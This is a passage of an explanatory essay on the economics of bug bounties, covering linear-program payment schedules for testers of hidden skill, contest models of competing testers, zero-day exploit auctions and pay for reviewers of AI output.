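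If the buyer knew that the tester was unskilled, many payment schedules would be equally cheap, because a tester who idles never finds a flaw and so any payment for findings rewards effort. The reason to favour the first finding is that skill is hidden, and a second finding is mostly evidence of ability.

This effect gets stronger as the number of flaws grows. With ten flaws and the same probabilities, an unskilled tester finds at least one 89% of the time, and a skilled tester almost always does. A single payment of about $1,120 for the first finding would motivate both, and the skilled tester would earn only about $120 above cost.

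The program also shows which costs matter most to the buyer. Dütting and colleagues present its dual, a companion program whose variables measure how much the minimum payment changes when a constraint becomes slightly easier to meet. In the two-flaw example, lowering the cost of a search by $100 reduces the expected payment by $100 for an unskilled tester and by $233 for a skilled one. The buyer might lower this cost by giving testers a ready-made copy of the product to work on. If half of all testers are skilled, the $100 reduction saves the buyer an average of $167 per tester.

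### When the tester can stop after one finding

These results assume that the tester decides once whether to spend $1,000 searching for both flaws. If the tester instead searches for them one at a time, at $500 each, they can stop after either search. If a second finding pays nothing, every tester stops after the first. An unskilled tester has a one-in-five chance of finding each flaw, so a second finding must pay at least $2,500 to cover the $500 cost of continuing. If their first search fails, success in the second would earn them the payment for a first finding, so that payment must also be at least $2,500. The cheapest schedule that ensures both searches is therefore $2,500 for each finding, and the skilled tester again expects $3,000.

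A buyer who wrongly assumed that testers choose their effort only once would therefore reward only the first finding and get at most one flaw from each tester. A skilled tester would return 0.84 flaws on average, compared with 1.2 if they searched for both. Security testing usually involves many small decisions about whether to continue, so the flat bounty per finding seems the safer starting point.

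### Whom to recruit

The buyer must still compare this with recruiting only skilled testers. Suppose each flaw is worth $5,000 and the search is again a single decision. Paying $833 per finding attracts only skilled testers, because it just covers their cost and is too little to make searching worthwhile for unskilled ones. The buyer's expected profit from a skilled search is then 1.2 × $5,000 − $1,000 = $5,000.

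If everyone searches under the $2,778 schedule, the buyer expects to earn $3,667 from a skilled tester and $1,000 from an unskilled one. Recruiting only skilled testers saves $1,333 on each skilled tester but gives up $1,000 on each unskilled one, so it is better when more than 3/7 of testers (about 43%) are skilled. With the flat bounty of $2,500, the threshold is one third. The buyer therefore recruits unskilled testers over a somewhat wider range of skilled shares under the better schedule.

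The optimised schedule raises the buyer's expected profit by at most $222, or 13%, over the better of two flat bounties, $833 or $2,500 per finding. The gain reaches this maximum when exactly a third of testers are skilled, and there is no gain once the skilled share exceeds 3/7.

### Caps and uncertain inputs

A buyer with a limited budget can add a cap, *t*(*i*, *x*) ≤ *B*, which is also linear. In the two-flaw example with a single search, no schedule can recruit unskilled testers if *B* is below $2,778, since they return a finding only 36% of the time. The flat bounty would need a cap of at least $5,000 to cover a tester who finds both flaws. The buyer can also cap the average payment across testers, or treat *B* as a variable and minimise it.

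If the buyer is unsure how common skilled testers are, they can consider several priors. They add one more unknown, *z*, to the linear program, require *z* to be no greater than the expected profit under each prior, and maximise *z*. For a given assignment of efforts, this gives the highest expected profit the buyer can guarantee across those priors. Suppose the skilled share could be 30% or 60%. Recruiting everyone earns $1,800 at 30% and $2,600 at 60%, while recruiting only the skilled earns $1,500 at 30% and $3,000 at 60%. A buyer who wants the best worst case recruits everyone, because the lowest expected profit is then $1,800 rather than $1,500.

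Errors in the success probabilities can do more damage. The optimal schedule pays unskilled testers just enough to cover their cost of searching, so even a small overestimate of their chance of success can deter all of them. Suppose the buyer pays $2,778 in the belief that an unskilled tester has a 0.2 chance of finding each flaw, when the chance is really 0.15. Unskilled testers would then expect to earn only $771 from a search that costs them $1,000, so none would search. If 40% of testers are skilled, the buyer's profit drops from the predicted $2,067 to $1,467, which is less than the $2,000 available from recruiting only skilled testers.

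To protect against this, the buyer can require the schedule to satisfy the participation and incentive constraints under every plausible set of probabilities. Covering both 0.15 and 0.2 raises the payment for the first finding to $3,604 and the skilled tester's expected pay to $3,027. Protection against a fairly small error therefore costs slightly more than the optimised schedule had saved on skilled testers.

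Simpler schedules may work better when there are unknowns. The simplest is a fixed share of the buyer's value, such as $2,500 for a $5,000 flaw. In the light-work and heavy-work example from Dütting and colleagues, the best fixed share earns the buyer 3, against 3.5 for the best contract. But they also describe a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll, which shows that when a buyer knows only some of the actions a worker could take, a fixed share gives the best guarantee against the others.

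Guruganesh and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for when skill is also hidden. If all types have the same effort costs, the profit from the best fixed share is at least the largest possible joint gain divided by a constant multiple of *n* log *T*. This can be a small fraction of the joint gain, and they show that no better general guarantee exists. However, their worst cases are built to be difficult, and the two-flaw example suggests that the loss may be slight in ordinary cases.

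### How hard the computation is

With two types and two effort levels, the buyer needs to solve at most four small linear programs. The number of programs grows rapidly as more types are added, and researchers have asked whether a shortcut can avoid this growth.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, proposed having a computer design new rules for each situation, an approach now called automated mechanism design. They studied problems without payments, in which participants report their preferences and the rules select an outcome. Finding the best rules that involve no randomness is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case without the running time growing very rapidly as the case gets larger. The problem becomes tractable if the rules may choose outcomes at random.

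Fixed rules either choose an outcome or don't, so each unknown must be 0 or 1. With random choice, each unknown is a probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so the problem becomes a linear program. According to *Open problem* (2026), finding the best fixed rules can be hard even when only one participant reports a type, but random rules would be unacceptable in many real applications.

Payments can take any value, but the choice of effort is still all-or-nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues show that, with many types and outcomes, getting within a certain small percentage of the maximum profit is NP-hard, whether the buyer offers one schedule or a menu. This holds even when each tester has only five possible actions.

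In testing terms, the proof is about a product with many areas, each with a specialist who can find flaws in that area and up to three neighbouring ones. Each area also has a user who will stumble on a flaw there without effort. The buyer must choose which areas to reward. Every specialist needs at least one rewarded area within reach, but each extra rewarded area means paying another accidental finder. The cheapest solution uses as few areas as possible, and finding it is the dominating set problem, a classic hard problem in graph theory.

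The difficulty disappears when the number of types is fixed and small. The best single schedule is also easy to compute with many types if there are few outcomes. The points at which some type switches from one effort to another divide the possible payment schedules into regions. No type changes effort within a region, so the buyer can solve one linear program for each region, and there are not too many regions when there are few outcomes.

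Computing the best menu of payment schedules is harder. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that guaranteeing any constant fraction of the best menu's profit is NP-hard, even with only four outcomes and a fixed number of actions. With two outcomes the problem is easy, because a menu earns no more than a single schedule. The case of three outcomes was still open when they wrote.

Nobody knows in general how much a buyer loses by offering a single payment schedule instead of a menu of them. Guruganesh and colleagues constructed cases in which the best menu earns the buyer almost twice as much as the best single schedule, but they could not establish whether the ratio can grow without limit.

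### Menus with a lottery

Castiglioni and colleagues avoid this difficulty by having the buyer choose the payment schedule at random. The tester reports a type, the buyer draws a schedule from a lottery meant for that type, and the tester sees the schedule before choosing how hard to work. A computer can find lotteries that bring the buyer's profit as close as desired to the best possible, in a reasonable time even with many types. The linear program has relatively few constraints but an enormous number of unknowns, one for each schedule the lottery might contain, so the algorithm works on the dual program and generates only the schedules it needs.

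There may be no best lottery. In one example, three types are equally common. The first can produce a result worth 1 to the buyer at no cost. The third needs a payment of 1/4 to produce a different result, worth 3/4. The second can produce either result at no cost, so it can pretend to be the third type and collect the 1/4. To prevent this, the buyer has to pay the second type 1/4 as well. If the buyer paid this for the result worth 1, the first type would collect it too, so the buyer instead attaches the payment to a worthless result that only the second type can produce.

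The buyer wants this worthless result to happen as rarely as possible, so the buyer offers a tiny chance of a schedule that pays a huge amount for that result. For example, the second type has a 0.3% chance of receiving a schedule that pays about 83 times the value of the buyer's best result. Otherwise, it receives no payment and produces the result worth 1. The buyer can always do slightly better by making the large payment rarer and larger.

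A pseudonymous tester would have good reason to doubt that the buyer will run such a lottery fairly, or pay out if the large schedule comes up. A cap on payments would rule out the extreme versions. Most bounty buyers probably don't need the lottery, since they could hardly estimate success probabilities for more than a few types of tester.

### Learning from results

A buyer who does not know *f* could try different payment schedules and learn from the outcomes. Researchers judge such methods by their *regret*, the total profit lost compared with using the best fixed schedule from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of testers, the average loss per tester approaches zero.

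*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies a buyer who meets one tester after another. Each tester chooses whether to work, and the buyer sees only the results. The buyer knows how likely each result is in either case, but not the tester's cost of effort. Under any payment schedule, testers whose cost is below some threshold work and the rest don't, so the buyer only has to learn where to set the threshold. For each threshold, a linear program finds the cheapest schedule.

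With *N* testers whose costs vary arbitrarily, the regret grows like *N*^(2/3) regardless of the number of outcomes, so halving the average regret per tester takes about eight times as many testers. If every tester has the same unknown cost, the regret grows roughly like the square root of *N*, and halving the average takes about four times as many. In that case, the buyer tries schedules that narrow down the cost step by step, then uses one that pays slightly more than the estimated cost requires.

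Learning the outcome probabilities as well is much slower. Poiani and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and others in which the exponent is 1 − 1/(2*m* + 1) for *m* outcomes, with a proof that no method can do much better in general. In the two-flaw example *m* is 3, so halving the average loss would take about 128 times as many testers. Halving it when learning the best fixed share takes only about eight times as many, but the loss is then measured against the best fixed share rather than the best schedule of any kind.

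A programme that receives a few valid reports a month seems unlikely to learn a complicated payment schedule this way before the product changes. The methods also assume that each tester responds only to the current offer, but a tester who expected the bounty to rise after a run of empty reports might hold a finding back.

### Linear programs for related problems

Similar linear programs can compute payments that reward honest opinions nobody can verify. In *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, Witkowski (2012) considers buyers on an auction site who rate a seller. The site pays each buyer based on their own rating and another buyer's. A buyer's expected payment is a sum of unknown payments weighted by known beliefs, so the conditions for honesty are linear in those payments.

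In a constructed example, a buyer who had a good experience thinks there is a 90% chance that the next buyer will too. After a bad experience, the buyer puts that chance at 60%. Lying in either direction would earn the buyer $1 from an outside source. The cheapest payments that make honesty worthwhile are $1.67 when both buyers' ratings are good, $5 when both are bad and nothing when they differ. After a good experience, an honest rating earns 0.9 × $1.67 = $1.50, and a lie earns 0.1 × $5 + $1 = $1.50.

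These payments work only because a buyer's own experience changes what they expect the next buyer's to be. Otherwise, no payments could satisfy both honesty conditions. Witkowski finds that honest feedback is impossible to secure in the basic auction setting, but becomes possible if buyers believe there is a small chance that the seller always cooperates. A bounty buyer could face a similar problem when paying several reviewers to judge a report whose validity is hard to establish.

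Linear programs have also been useful to people selling flaws. *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (Guo, Hata and Babar, 2020) models the sale of an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Some bidders, such as police and intelligence agencies, want to use the exploit. They see its full details and pay to delay its disclosure. The maker learns only what the exploit can do, and bids for earlier disclosure so it can fix the flaw.

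The auction gives each bidder a weight and each possible disclosure date a bonus or penalty. For each date, it adds up the weighted bids and applies the bonus or penalty, then selects the date with the highest total. It charges each bidder based on how their presence affects the others. Bidders do best by bidding honestly whatever the weights, bonuses and penalties are, so the seller can tune them to raise revenue. In a simple test case with a known optimum, an auction tuned this way earned nearly 80% of the highest possible revenue.

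*Optimizing Affine Maximizer Auctions via Linear Programming* (Guo, Hata and Babar, 2020), a companion paper, does the tuning with a linear program. A small change in the weights usually leaves the chosen date the same, and revenue is then approximately linear in the weights, although it is not linear overall. The program finds the best small change, and the seller repeats the process from there. With 100 numbers to tune, an earlier method would have had to check 3¹⁰⁰ neighbouring combinations at every step, while the linear program has only 100 unknowns.

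This process can stop at an auction that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The companion paper proves that, with one bidder on each side, the best auction of this kind loses at most what the seller could have earned from the maker alone. That loss is small if attackers pay far more than makers. The paper cites older prices of $80,000 to $200,000 for attacks on Google's Chrome browser, when Google's bounties for serious flaws ran from $500 to $15,000. But the auction maximises the seller's revenue by leaving users exposed for longer.

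*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) gives a program that minimises the largest payment a client might have to make. The client pays for a high-quality AI model, but the provider can secretly send requests to a cheaper one. The client can also leave at any time, for reasons the provider may not know. The contract must therefore make using the better model worthwhile for the provider, whatever rule the client uses to decide when to leave.

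Two obvious contracts fail this test. In the first, the client pays for each success but leaves after the first one. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model that costs less to reach a success. In the paper's data from a public leaderboard, one Claude model succeeded 1.22 times as often as an older one but cost 3.36 times as much, so the provider would use the older model. In the second contract, the client pays only when every task succeeds and leaves after the first failure, so the provider is never paid. A bounty buyer who closes a programme after the first valid report creates the same kind of problem for testers asked to search thoroughly.

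The full program has an unknown for every possible sequence of results and a constraint for every rule for leaving, so it is far too large to solve except for short contracts. Velasevic and colleagues show that the solution still has a simple form based on likelihood ratios. The payment depends on how much more likely the whole sequence of results is under the good model than under the cheap one.

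Their provider's abilities are known and only its choice of model is hidden, so the contract need not account for information rents. A preliminary search found no published linear program for paying AI red-teamers, the people who probe AI systems for safety failures, when both their skill and their effort are hidden. A buyer could adapt the general program above, but would first need estimates of how often testers of each type find each kind of failure.

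## Several testers competing for the same reward

A tester who searches alone collects the bounty whenever they find the flaw. In an open programme, someone else may find it too, and usually only one of them gets paid. Whether a search is worthwhile therefore depends on how many others are searching, which in turn depends on the bounty.

*Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, by Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, models competition between testers as a contest. The buyer invites *n* testers and offers a prize *v*. The flaw exists with probability *μ*, and a tester who searches finds an existing flaw with probability *q*, independently of the others. Each tester knows their own cost of searching but only the distribution of everyone else's. They all decide at the same time whether to search. In *Crowdsearch*, the fuller version of the model by Gersbach and colleagues,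 a random draw decides who wins if several testers find the flaw. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, by Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), combines the random draw with uncertainty about whether the flaw exists, and uses the model to study planted flaws.

### Why testers use a threshold

Each tester searches only when their cost is at or below some threshold. Their chance of winning depends on the flaw and on what their rivals do, but not on their own cost, because the rivals cannot see it. A tester who would search at a cost of $500 would therefore also search at $300, since they would expect the same prize money at a lower cost.

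A tester whose cost equals the threshold must expect to break even. If that tester expected a profit, testers with slightly higher costs would also search. If that tester expected a loss, they would stay out. So when all testers use the same threshold *c*\*, it must equal the prize money a searcher expects. Because that expected prize money itself depends on *c*\*, the solution is called a fixed point.

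The expected prize money is easy to work out. Whenever anyone finds the flaw, exactly one searcher wins, and all searchers have the same chance of being that person. A searcher's chance of winning is therefore the probability that someone finds the flaw divided by the expected number of searchers. If *F*(*c*) is the share of testers whose cost is at most *c*, the threshold solves

*c*\* = *vμ*[1 − (1 − *qF*(*c*\*))ⁿ] / (*nF*(*c*\*)).

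The left side increases with *c*\*, while the right side falls because a higher threshold means more rivals. The two sides can be equal at only one value of *c*\*, so there is only one threshold that all testers could share.

Testers might also settle on different thresholds. Gersbach and colleagues rule this out with a condition on how strongly one tester responds to another, and give an example where the condition fails. Two testers compete for a prize of 5/7, a search always finds the flaw, and 40% of possible costs lie between 3/7 and 4/7. Any two thresholds in that range that add up to 1 are then stable. With thresholds of 3/7 and 4/7, one tester searches 40% of the time and the other 80%, and they find the flaw with probability 88%. If both use a threshold of 1/2, each searches 60% of the time and the probability falls to 84%. The buyer would prefer the unequal thresholds, but nothing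 in the contest leads the testers to choose them.

### Two testers

In a constructed example, each of two testers has a search cost that is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10,000. The flaw exists with probability 1/2, and a tester who searches finds it with probability 1/2 if it exists. Finding it is worth $20,000 to the buyer.

A searcher finds the flaw with probability 1/4. If the rival uses the threshold *c*, the rival searches with probability *c* and finds an existing flaw with probability *c*/2. When both testers find it, each wins half the time, so the rival reduces the searcher's expected prize money by a fraction *c*/4. At the threshold,

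*c* = (*v*/4)(1 − *c*/4), which rearranges to *c* = 4*v*/(16 + *v*).

To find the best prize, it is easier to choose the threshold first. Each searcher expects to receive *c*, and each of the two testers searches with probability *c*, so the buyer expects to pay 2*c*². The flaw exists and someone finds it with probability *c*/2 − *c*²/8, and a find is worth 2. The buyer's expected profit is therefore

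*c* − *c*²/4 − 2*c*² = *c* − 9*c*²/4.

This is highest at *c* = 2/9, and the prize that produces this threshold is 16/17, or about $9,400.

Even at the prize that is best for the buyer, there is a 60% chance that nobody searches, and the testers find an existing flaw only 21% of the time. The buyer expects to pay 8/81 and make a profit of 1/9. Half of the expected payment covers the cost of searching, and the rest is information rent. A threshold of 2/5 would maximise the combined gain of the buyer and the testers, but it would require a prize of 16/9 and leave the buyer a profit of only 0.04.

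With one tester the best prize would be 1, and with three it would be about 0.90. The buyer's profit rises from 0.06 with one tester to 0.11 with two and 0.15 with three. In general, Gersbach and colleagues find that the best prize increases with the value of the flaw but can rise or fall as the number of testers grows.

### When inviting more testers backfires

If the prize stays the same, each extra tester lowers everybody's threshold. Usually the extra tester more than makes up for this, but not always.

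Spreading the same amount of searching over more testers makes it less reliable, because nobody coordinates them. Suppose that an average of one tester searches, and that a search always finds the flaw. With one tester who always searches, the buyer is certain to learn of the flaw. With two testers who each search half the time, there is a 25% chance that nobody searches. With ten who each search a tenth of the time, the chance is 35%.

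In one example from Gersbach and colleagues, most testers have costs close to 1, the prize is 1, and a search always finds the flaw. Testers search if their cost is below a threshold, which falls only from 0.915 to 0.895 when a third tester is invited. But because so few testers have low costs, the chance that any given tester searches drops from 17% to 11%. The chance that at least one tester finds the flaw falls from 31.1% to 29.2%, drops very slightly again with a fourth tester, and then starts to recover as more are added.

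This problem arises when a search is likely to succeed, because a second search is then often redundant. When costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the condition in *Crowdsearch* implies that extra testers always help if *q* is below about 0.72, whatever the prize. The problem therefore does not arise in the two-tester example, where *q* is 1/2. When costs are bunched near 1, as in the example above, the cutoff is only about 0.09. Under a fairly mild condition on costs, adding testers always improves discovery once the crowd is large enough, so the problem mainly concerns small private programmes.

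### Why an unlimited crowd can miss the flaw

Even a very large crowd of testers may miss the flaw, because a fixed prize can motivate only a limited number of them to search. Suppose the prize is 1, the flaw certainly exists, and the cheapest search costs 0.25. The searchers together cannot expect to receive more than 1, and each will search only if they expect to receive at least 0.25. So on average at most four people will search, however many the buyer invites.

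The table shows the chance of discovery in two cases that Gersbach and colleagues computed, each with a prize of 1 and *q* = 1/2.

| Testers invited | Costs from 0 to 1 | Costs from 0.25 to 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 77.7% | 48.4% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 79.0% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 79.4% |

In the last column, the chance of discovery approaches 79.7% and the expected number of searchers approaches 3.19. Increasing the crowd from 1,000 to 2,000 adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of discovery. Doubling the prize would raise the limit on that chance to 98%.

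As the crowd grows, the threshold falls towards the lowest possible cost, 0.25. If it stayed any higher, the expected number of searchers would grow without limit, and the prize could not cover their costs. Only testers with costs close to 0.25 remain, and because their costs are nearly identical, they earn almost no information rent. A large open programme therefore largely solves the buyer's problem of hidden costs, although it doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the flaw.

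The buyer might not want a guarantee anyway. An extra search is worth its cost only if the chance that everyone else has missed the flaw, times *q*, times the value of finding it, is at least 0.25. If the flaw is worth 2, the buyer should stop when that chance falls to 25%. In an unlimited crowd, a prize of about 0.92 achieves this.

In the middle column, some testers have costs close to zero, and the crowd becomes practically certain to find the flaw as it grows. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that costs could be this low if many testers search for enjoyment or reputation. Their model assumes that these testers are as likely to find the flaw as anyone else, which seems doubtful for a flaw that takes weeks of specialist work.

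### Adding a paid expert

A buyer can also hire an expert who searches regardless of the prize. This adds a search but discourages the crowd from searching, because they now face a rival who is certain to take part.

In the two-tester example, suppose the expert finds an existing flaw with probability 1/2 and competes for the same prize of 16/17. The other testers' threshold falls from 0.22 to 0.17, but the chance that someone finds an existing flaw rises from 21% to 58%, compared with 50% for the expert alone.

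Adding a weak expert can make discovery less likely. In the example where most costs are close to 1, adding an expert who finds the flaw only 11% of the time reduces the chance of discovery from 31.1% to 29.2%, exactly as inviting a third tester would. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that a hired expert must be good enough relative to the crowd.

The buyer could instead pay the crowd only if the expert misses the flaw. In the two-tester example, this lowers the threshold further, to 0.11, and discovery falls slightly, to 56%. The buyer expects to pay the crowd only 0.03. The buyer's profit before paying the expert is 0.53, compared with 0.11 without an expert, so the expert is worth a fee of up to 0.42. The average search costs 0.5, so a tester with average costs would not be worth hiring as the expert.

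All of this assumes that the expert actually searches. An expert on a fixed fee has the same reason to idle as the hourly tester in the opening example, unless the buyer can watch them work. If the expert can compete for the prize, a search earns them about 0.22 on average, which is too little to motivate an expert whose search costs 0.5.

### One prize or several

In the contest model, splitting the money into a first prize, a second prize and so on discourages testers. A tester who finds the flaw can win the first prize, but can win the second only if somebody else finds it too. Moving money from the first prize to the second therefore lowers what each tester can expect to win. Gersbach and colleagues show that, among schemes where a lower rank never pays more than a higher one, a single prize attracts the most testers and equal prizes attract the fewest.

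A buyer may still gain from splitting a prize that is too large. An example in *Crowdsearch* has two testers with costs between 0 and 1, a search that always finds the flaw, and a find worth 2 to the buyer. With a single prize of 1, the chance of discovery is 89% and the buyer's profit is 0.89. With prizes of 3/4 and 1/4, the chance of discovery drops to 84%, but the profit rises to 0.96 because the second prize often goes unclaimed. Two prizes of 1/2 would raise the profit to 1.

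But a single prize of 2/3 also earns the buyer 1. Splitting the prize helped only because the original prize attracted more searching than the buyer wanted to pay for. A buyer who can choose the size of the prize loses nothing by offering a single one.

*Optimal contest design* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2023) studies a buyer who wants as much total effort as possible for the money and sees some signal of how hard people worked. If the signal is accurate enough, the best contest gives equal prizes to everyone except one person, who gets nothing. One way to run it is to rank people by effort but ignore any effort above a cap, so that people have a reason to reach the cap but not to exceed it. If entering is costly, even the last person may need a small prize. Winner-takes-all is the best prize structure when contestants enjoy risk.

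This result would be dangerous to apply to an open bounty. The buyer benefits from effort only if somebody finds the flaw. The buyer also seldom sees evidence of effort from testers who find nothing, so prizes for almost everyone would attract people who did no work. The result seems better suited to a small invited team whose activity the buyer can log. Letina and colleagues also find that as the number of contestants grows, the best contest earns the buyer nearly as much as perfect control over effort would. So with many testers, a buyer who can measure effort well has little to gain from anything more complicated than a contest.

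### Who gets paid for a duplicate

When several testers report the same flaw, the buyer could pay the first, pay one at random, or split the prize equally. In the basic model, these rules are equivalent. If three testers find the flaw and each is equally likely to be first, each expects a third of the prize under any of the rules, so a risk-neutral tester would use the same threshold under all three.

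The buyer could also pay every finder in full. This removes the competition, so each tester can ignore the others when deciding whether to search. In the two-tester example, paying 8/9 to every finder produces the same threshold of 2/9 as paying 16/17 to one of them. The buyer's expected payment is also the same, because it depends only on how many testers search and what the marginal one needs to break even. However, the largest possible payment rises from 16/17 to 16/9.

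In practice, the rules differ in other ways:

- **Speed.** Paying the first finder encourages testers to report quickly. It also puts off slow testers, but this effect can be small. If one of the two testers always reports before the other, their thresholds become 0.24 and 0.21, and the chance of finding an existing flaw stays at about 21%.
- **Risk.** Testers who dislike risk would prefer a certain share of the prize to a chance of winning all of it. Sharing should therefore attract more of them for the same money.
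- **Cheating.** A tester who shares a prize with one rival could submit a second report from another account and raise their share from a half to two thirds. A random draw has the same weakness, and paying every finder in full is worse, since a tester could also pass the flaw on to friends. Paying only the first report avoids all of this.
- **Delay.** To share the prize or draw a winner, the buyer has to wait for other reports. If the buyer fixes the flaw during that time, nobody else can find it.

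In an open programme with anonymous testers, the risk of cheating seems reason enough to pay only the first person to find a flaw. Sharing the reward among everyone who finds the same flaw is more practical in a private programme where the buyer knows who the testers are and can set a closing date.

Some platforms also penalise duplicate reports. HackerOne, for example, lowers a tester's reputation score for submitting them. Zhou and Hui (2026), in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, find that such penalties can reduce the buyer's profit because testers spend time checking their reports instead of searching for flaws. This happens when the buyer is much worse than the testers at finding flaws and duplicates take little effort to process.

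### The mix of testers

Real testers differ in their chance of success as well as in their costs. Suppose one of the two testers in the example always finds an existing flaw when they search, and the other still finds it half the time. At a prize of 16/17, the stronger tester's threshold is 0.45. The weaker tester's threshold falls from 0.22 to 0.18, although their ability hasn't changed. Gersbach and colleagues show that testers with a higher chance of success always have higher thresholds, and that excluding either the weakest or the strongest testers can raise or lower the chance of discovery.

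In a very large crowd, whether a tester stays depends on their cost divided by their chance of success, the same ratio that decides whether a lone tester responds to a bounty. A large open programme retains the testers with the lowest ratio, who may be cheap amateurs or expensive specialists. If the two kinds have equal ratios, the buyer has the same chance of discovery with either, but needs more searches from the amateurs.

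Zhang, Demirezen and Kumar (2024), in *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-effective?*, study how the crowd of testers affects a buyer's total costs, including damage from attacks, bounties, responding to reports and fixing flaws. They find that a larger or more efficient crowd does not necessarily find flaws sooner or reduce total costs. The outcome depends on how complex the flaw is and how well the buyer can fix flaws. The right change to the bounty also depends on whether the experts or the novices have become more efficient.

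The one-flaw example with a single tester shows why the mix of skilled and unskilled testers could matter. In that example, a slightly more skilled pool sharply lowered the best bounty, because it was no longer worth paying extra to recruit unskilled testers. Making unskilled testers more efficient could raise the best bounty, because a smaller bounty would then be enough to recruit them, and the extra payment might become worthwhile.

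Zhou and Hui find another reason to cut the bounty as the crowd grows. In their model, some testers might exploit the flaw if the bounty is too low, while others never would. If the buyer sets the bounty high enough to stop the first group from exploiting the flaw, it must pay the same amount when someone in the second group finds the flaw first. This becomes more expensive as the second group grows, so the buyer may do better to lower the bounty and accept that the first group might exploit the flaw. The best bounty can also stay level, rise, or fall and then rise again as the crowd grows.

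### When testers choose how hard to search

In the contest model, testers choose only whether to search. Gersbach and colleagues justify this by arguing that getting started is often the main burden and that people tend to make a full effort once they have entered. Neither claim seems true of a tester who looks at a product for an hour each evening.

Zhou and Hui let testers choose any amount of effort. A tester's chance of finding the flaw first is their own effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a number representing the difficulty of the search. Consider a constructed example with a bounty of 9, a difficulty of 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, without attackers or the buyer's own search. A lone tester puts in 2 units of effort and finds the flaw 67% of the time. With two testers, each puts in 2.17 units and the chance of discovery is 81%. With three, each puts in 1.82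 units and the chance is 85%. The chance of discovery never exceeds 89%, however many testers join.

What a crowd can achieve is still limited when testers can adjust their effort. Their total effort cannot cost more than the bounty, so there is always some chance that everyone misses the flaw. But if the testers are identical, adding more of them now always increases the chance of discovery. The warning about inviting too many people seems to depend more on testers facing an all-or-nothing choice and not knowing who else will search.

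### When testers miss the same flaws

The contest model also assumes that testers succeed or fail independently. Testers who use the same tools and methods will tend to find and miss the same flaws. In the extreme case, either every searcher finds the flaw or none does. If *q* is 1/2, even an unlimited number of people searching for free would find it only half the time, whereas in the original model they would be practically certain to find it.

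With two testers, overlap makes little difference because they seldom both search. At a prize of 16/17, it lowers the chance of finding an existing flaw from 21% to 19%. Overlap matters much more in large programmes, where an extra tester helps only by noticing something the others would miss.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of bug bounty programmes, reports that finding more flaws gets harder for each tester and, to some extent, for all of them together. This suggests that testers tend to run out of ideas while flaws remain, and that newcomers can still find flaws the regulars have missed. If so, the buyer has reason to recruit testers with different methods, even if they are no more skilled than the current ones.

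## Planted flaws, qualifying tests and track records

Newcomers will search a well-tested product only if they have a reasonable chance of finding something, and every flaw that earlier testers reported leaves one fewer to find. Let *μ* be the probability that a flaw exists, *q* the probability that a search finds an existing flaw, and *c* the cost of a search. A lone risk-neutral tester searches if the bounty is at least *c*/(*μq*), so the minimum bounty rises in proportion to 1/*μ* as flaws become rarer. Suppose a search costs $1,000 and finds an existing flaw half the time. The bounty must then be at least $4,000 if *μ* is 1/2, $20,000 if it is 1/10, and $200,000 if it is 1/100.

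The problem remains when testers compete. In the contest model, the testers' threshold depends on the prize multiplied by *μ*, so to get the same amount of searching for a flaw ten times as rare, a buyer must offer ten times the prize.

The buyer still pays $1,000 per search on average in all three cases, because a larger bounty is paid less often. The information rent also stays the same. In the one-flaw example, if the flaw existed with probability 1/10 instead of for certain, the bounty needed to recruit unskilled testers would rise from $5,000 to $50,000, but a skilled tester would still expect to receive $3,000 for a $1,000 search.

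The problem with this bounty is its size. The buyer needs to have $200,000 available, and testers need to believe the buyer will pay it. Testers who dislike risk would want more than that for a one-in-200 chance of winning. A tester whose estimate of the flaw's probability is half the buyer's will stay out unless the bounty is at least $400,000.

### Paying people to check AI output

Rare errors cause a worse problem when the buyer pays for accuracy instead of findings. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies people who review the output of an AI system. The AI gets each item wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer privately chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and catches an error with probability *q*(*e*), so the final answer is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). The buyer cannot see the effort and pays according to which final answers are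 correct.

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is linear in the number of correct answers and reviewers are risk neutral, sustaining any given level of effort requires an expected payment of at least *C*/*p*, where the constant *C* depends on the effort. The expected payment itself therefore grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, because a reviewer who approves everything unread still gets paid for every item the AI got right.

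In a constructed example, effort *e* catches a share *e* of errors and costs the reviewer *e*²/2 dollars per item. If the buyer pays *R* dollars for each correct answer, the reviewer's best choice of effort is *pR*, where *p* is the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, the buyer must pay $80 per correct answer to get an effort of 0.8. Nearly every answer is correct, so the buyer pays almost $80 per item for effort that costs the reviewer 32 cents.

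A second theorem covers any payment rule that depends only on which final answers are correct and never pays less for more correct answers. Such rules include spot checks, bonuses for high scores and comparisons with other reviewers. For risk-neutral reviewers, the expected payment must be at least a constant times log(1/*p*). This bound still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but much more slowly than 1/*p*.

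The proof uses the same payment rule at every error rate, so a buyer who can redesign the rule as the AI improves can avoid the result. In the constructed example, the buyer could pay $550 for a batch of 1,000 items if every answer is correct, and nothing otherwise. A reviewer who does no work has a 0.004% chance of being paid. Full effort costs the reviewer $500 and catches every error. It is the reviewer's best choice, so the buyer pays 55 cents an item. But to apply this rule, the buyer must know the right answer to all 1,000 items, and a buyer who knew that would not need a reviewer.

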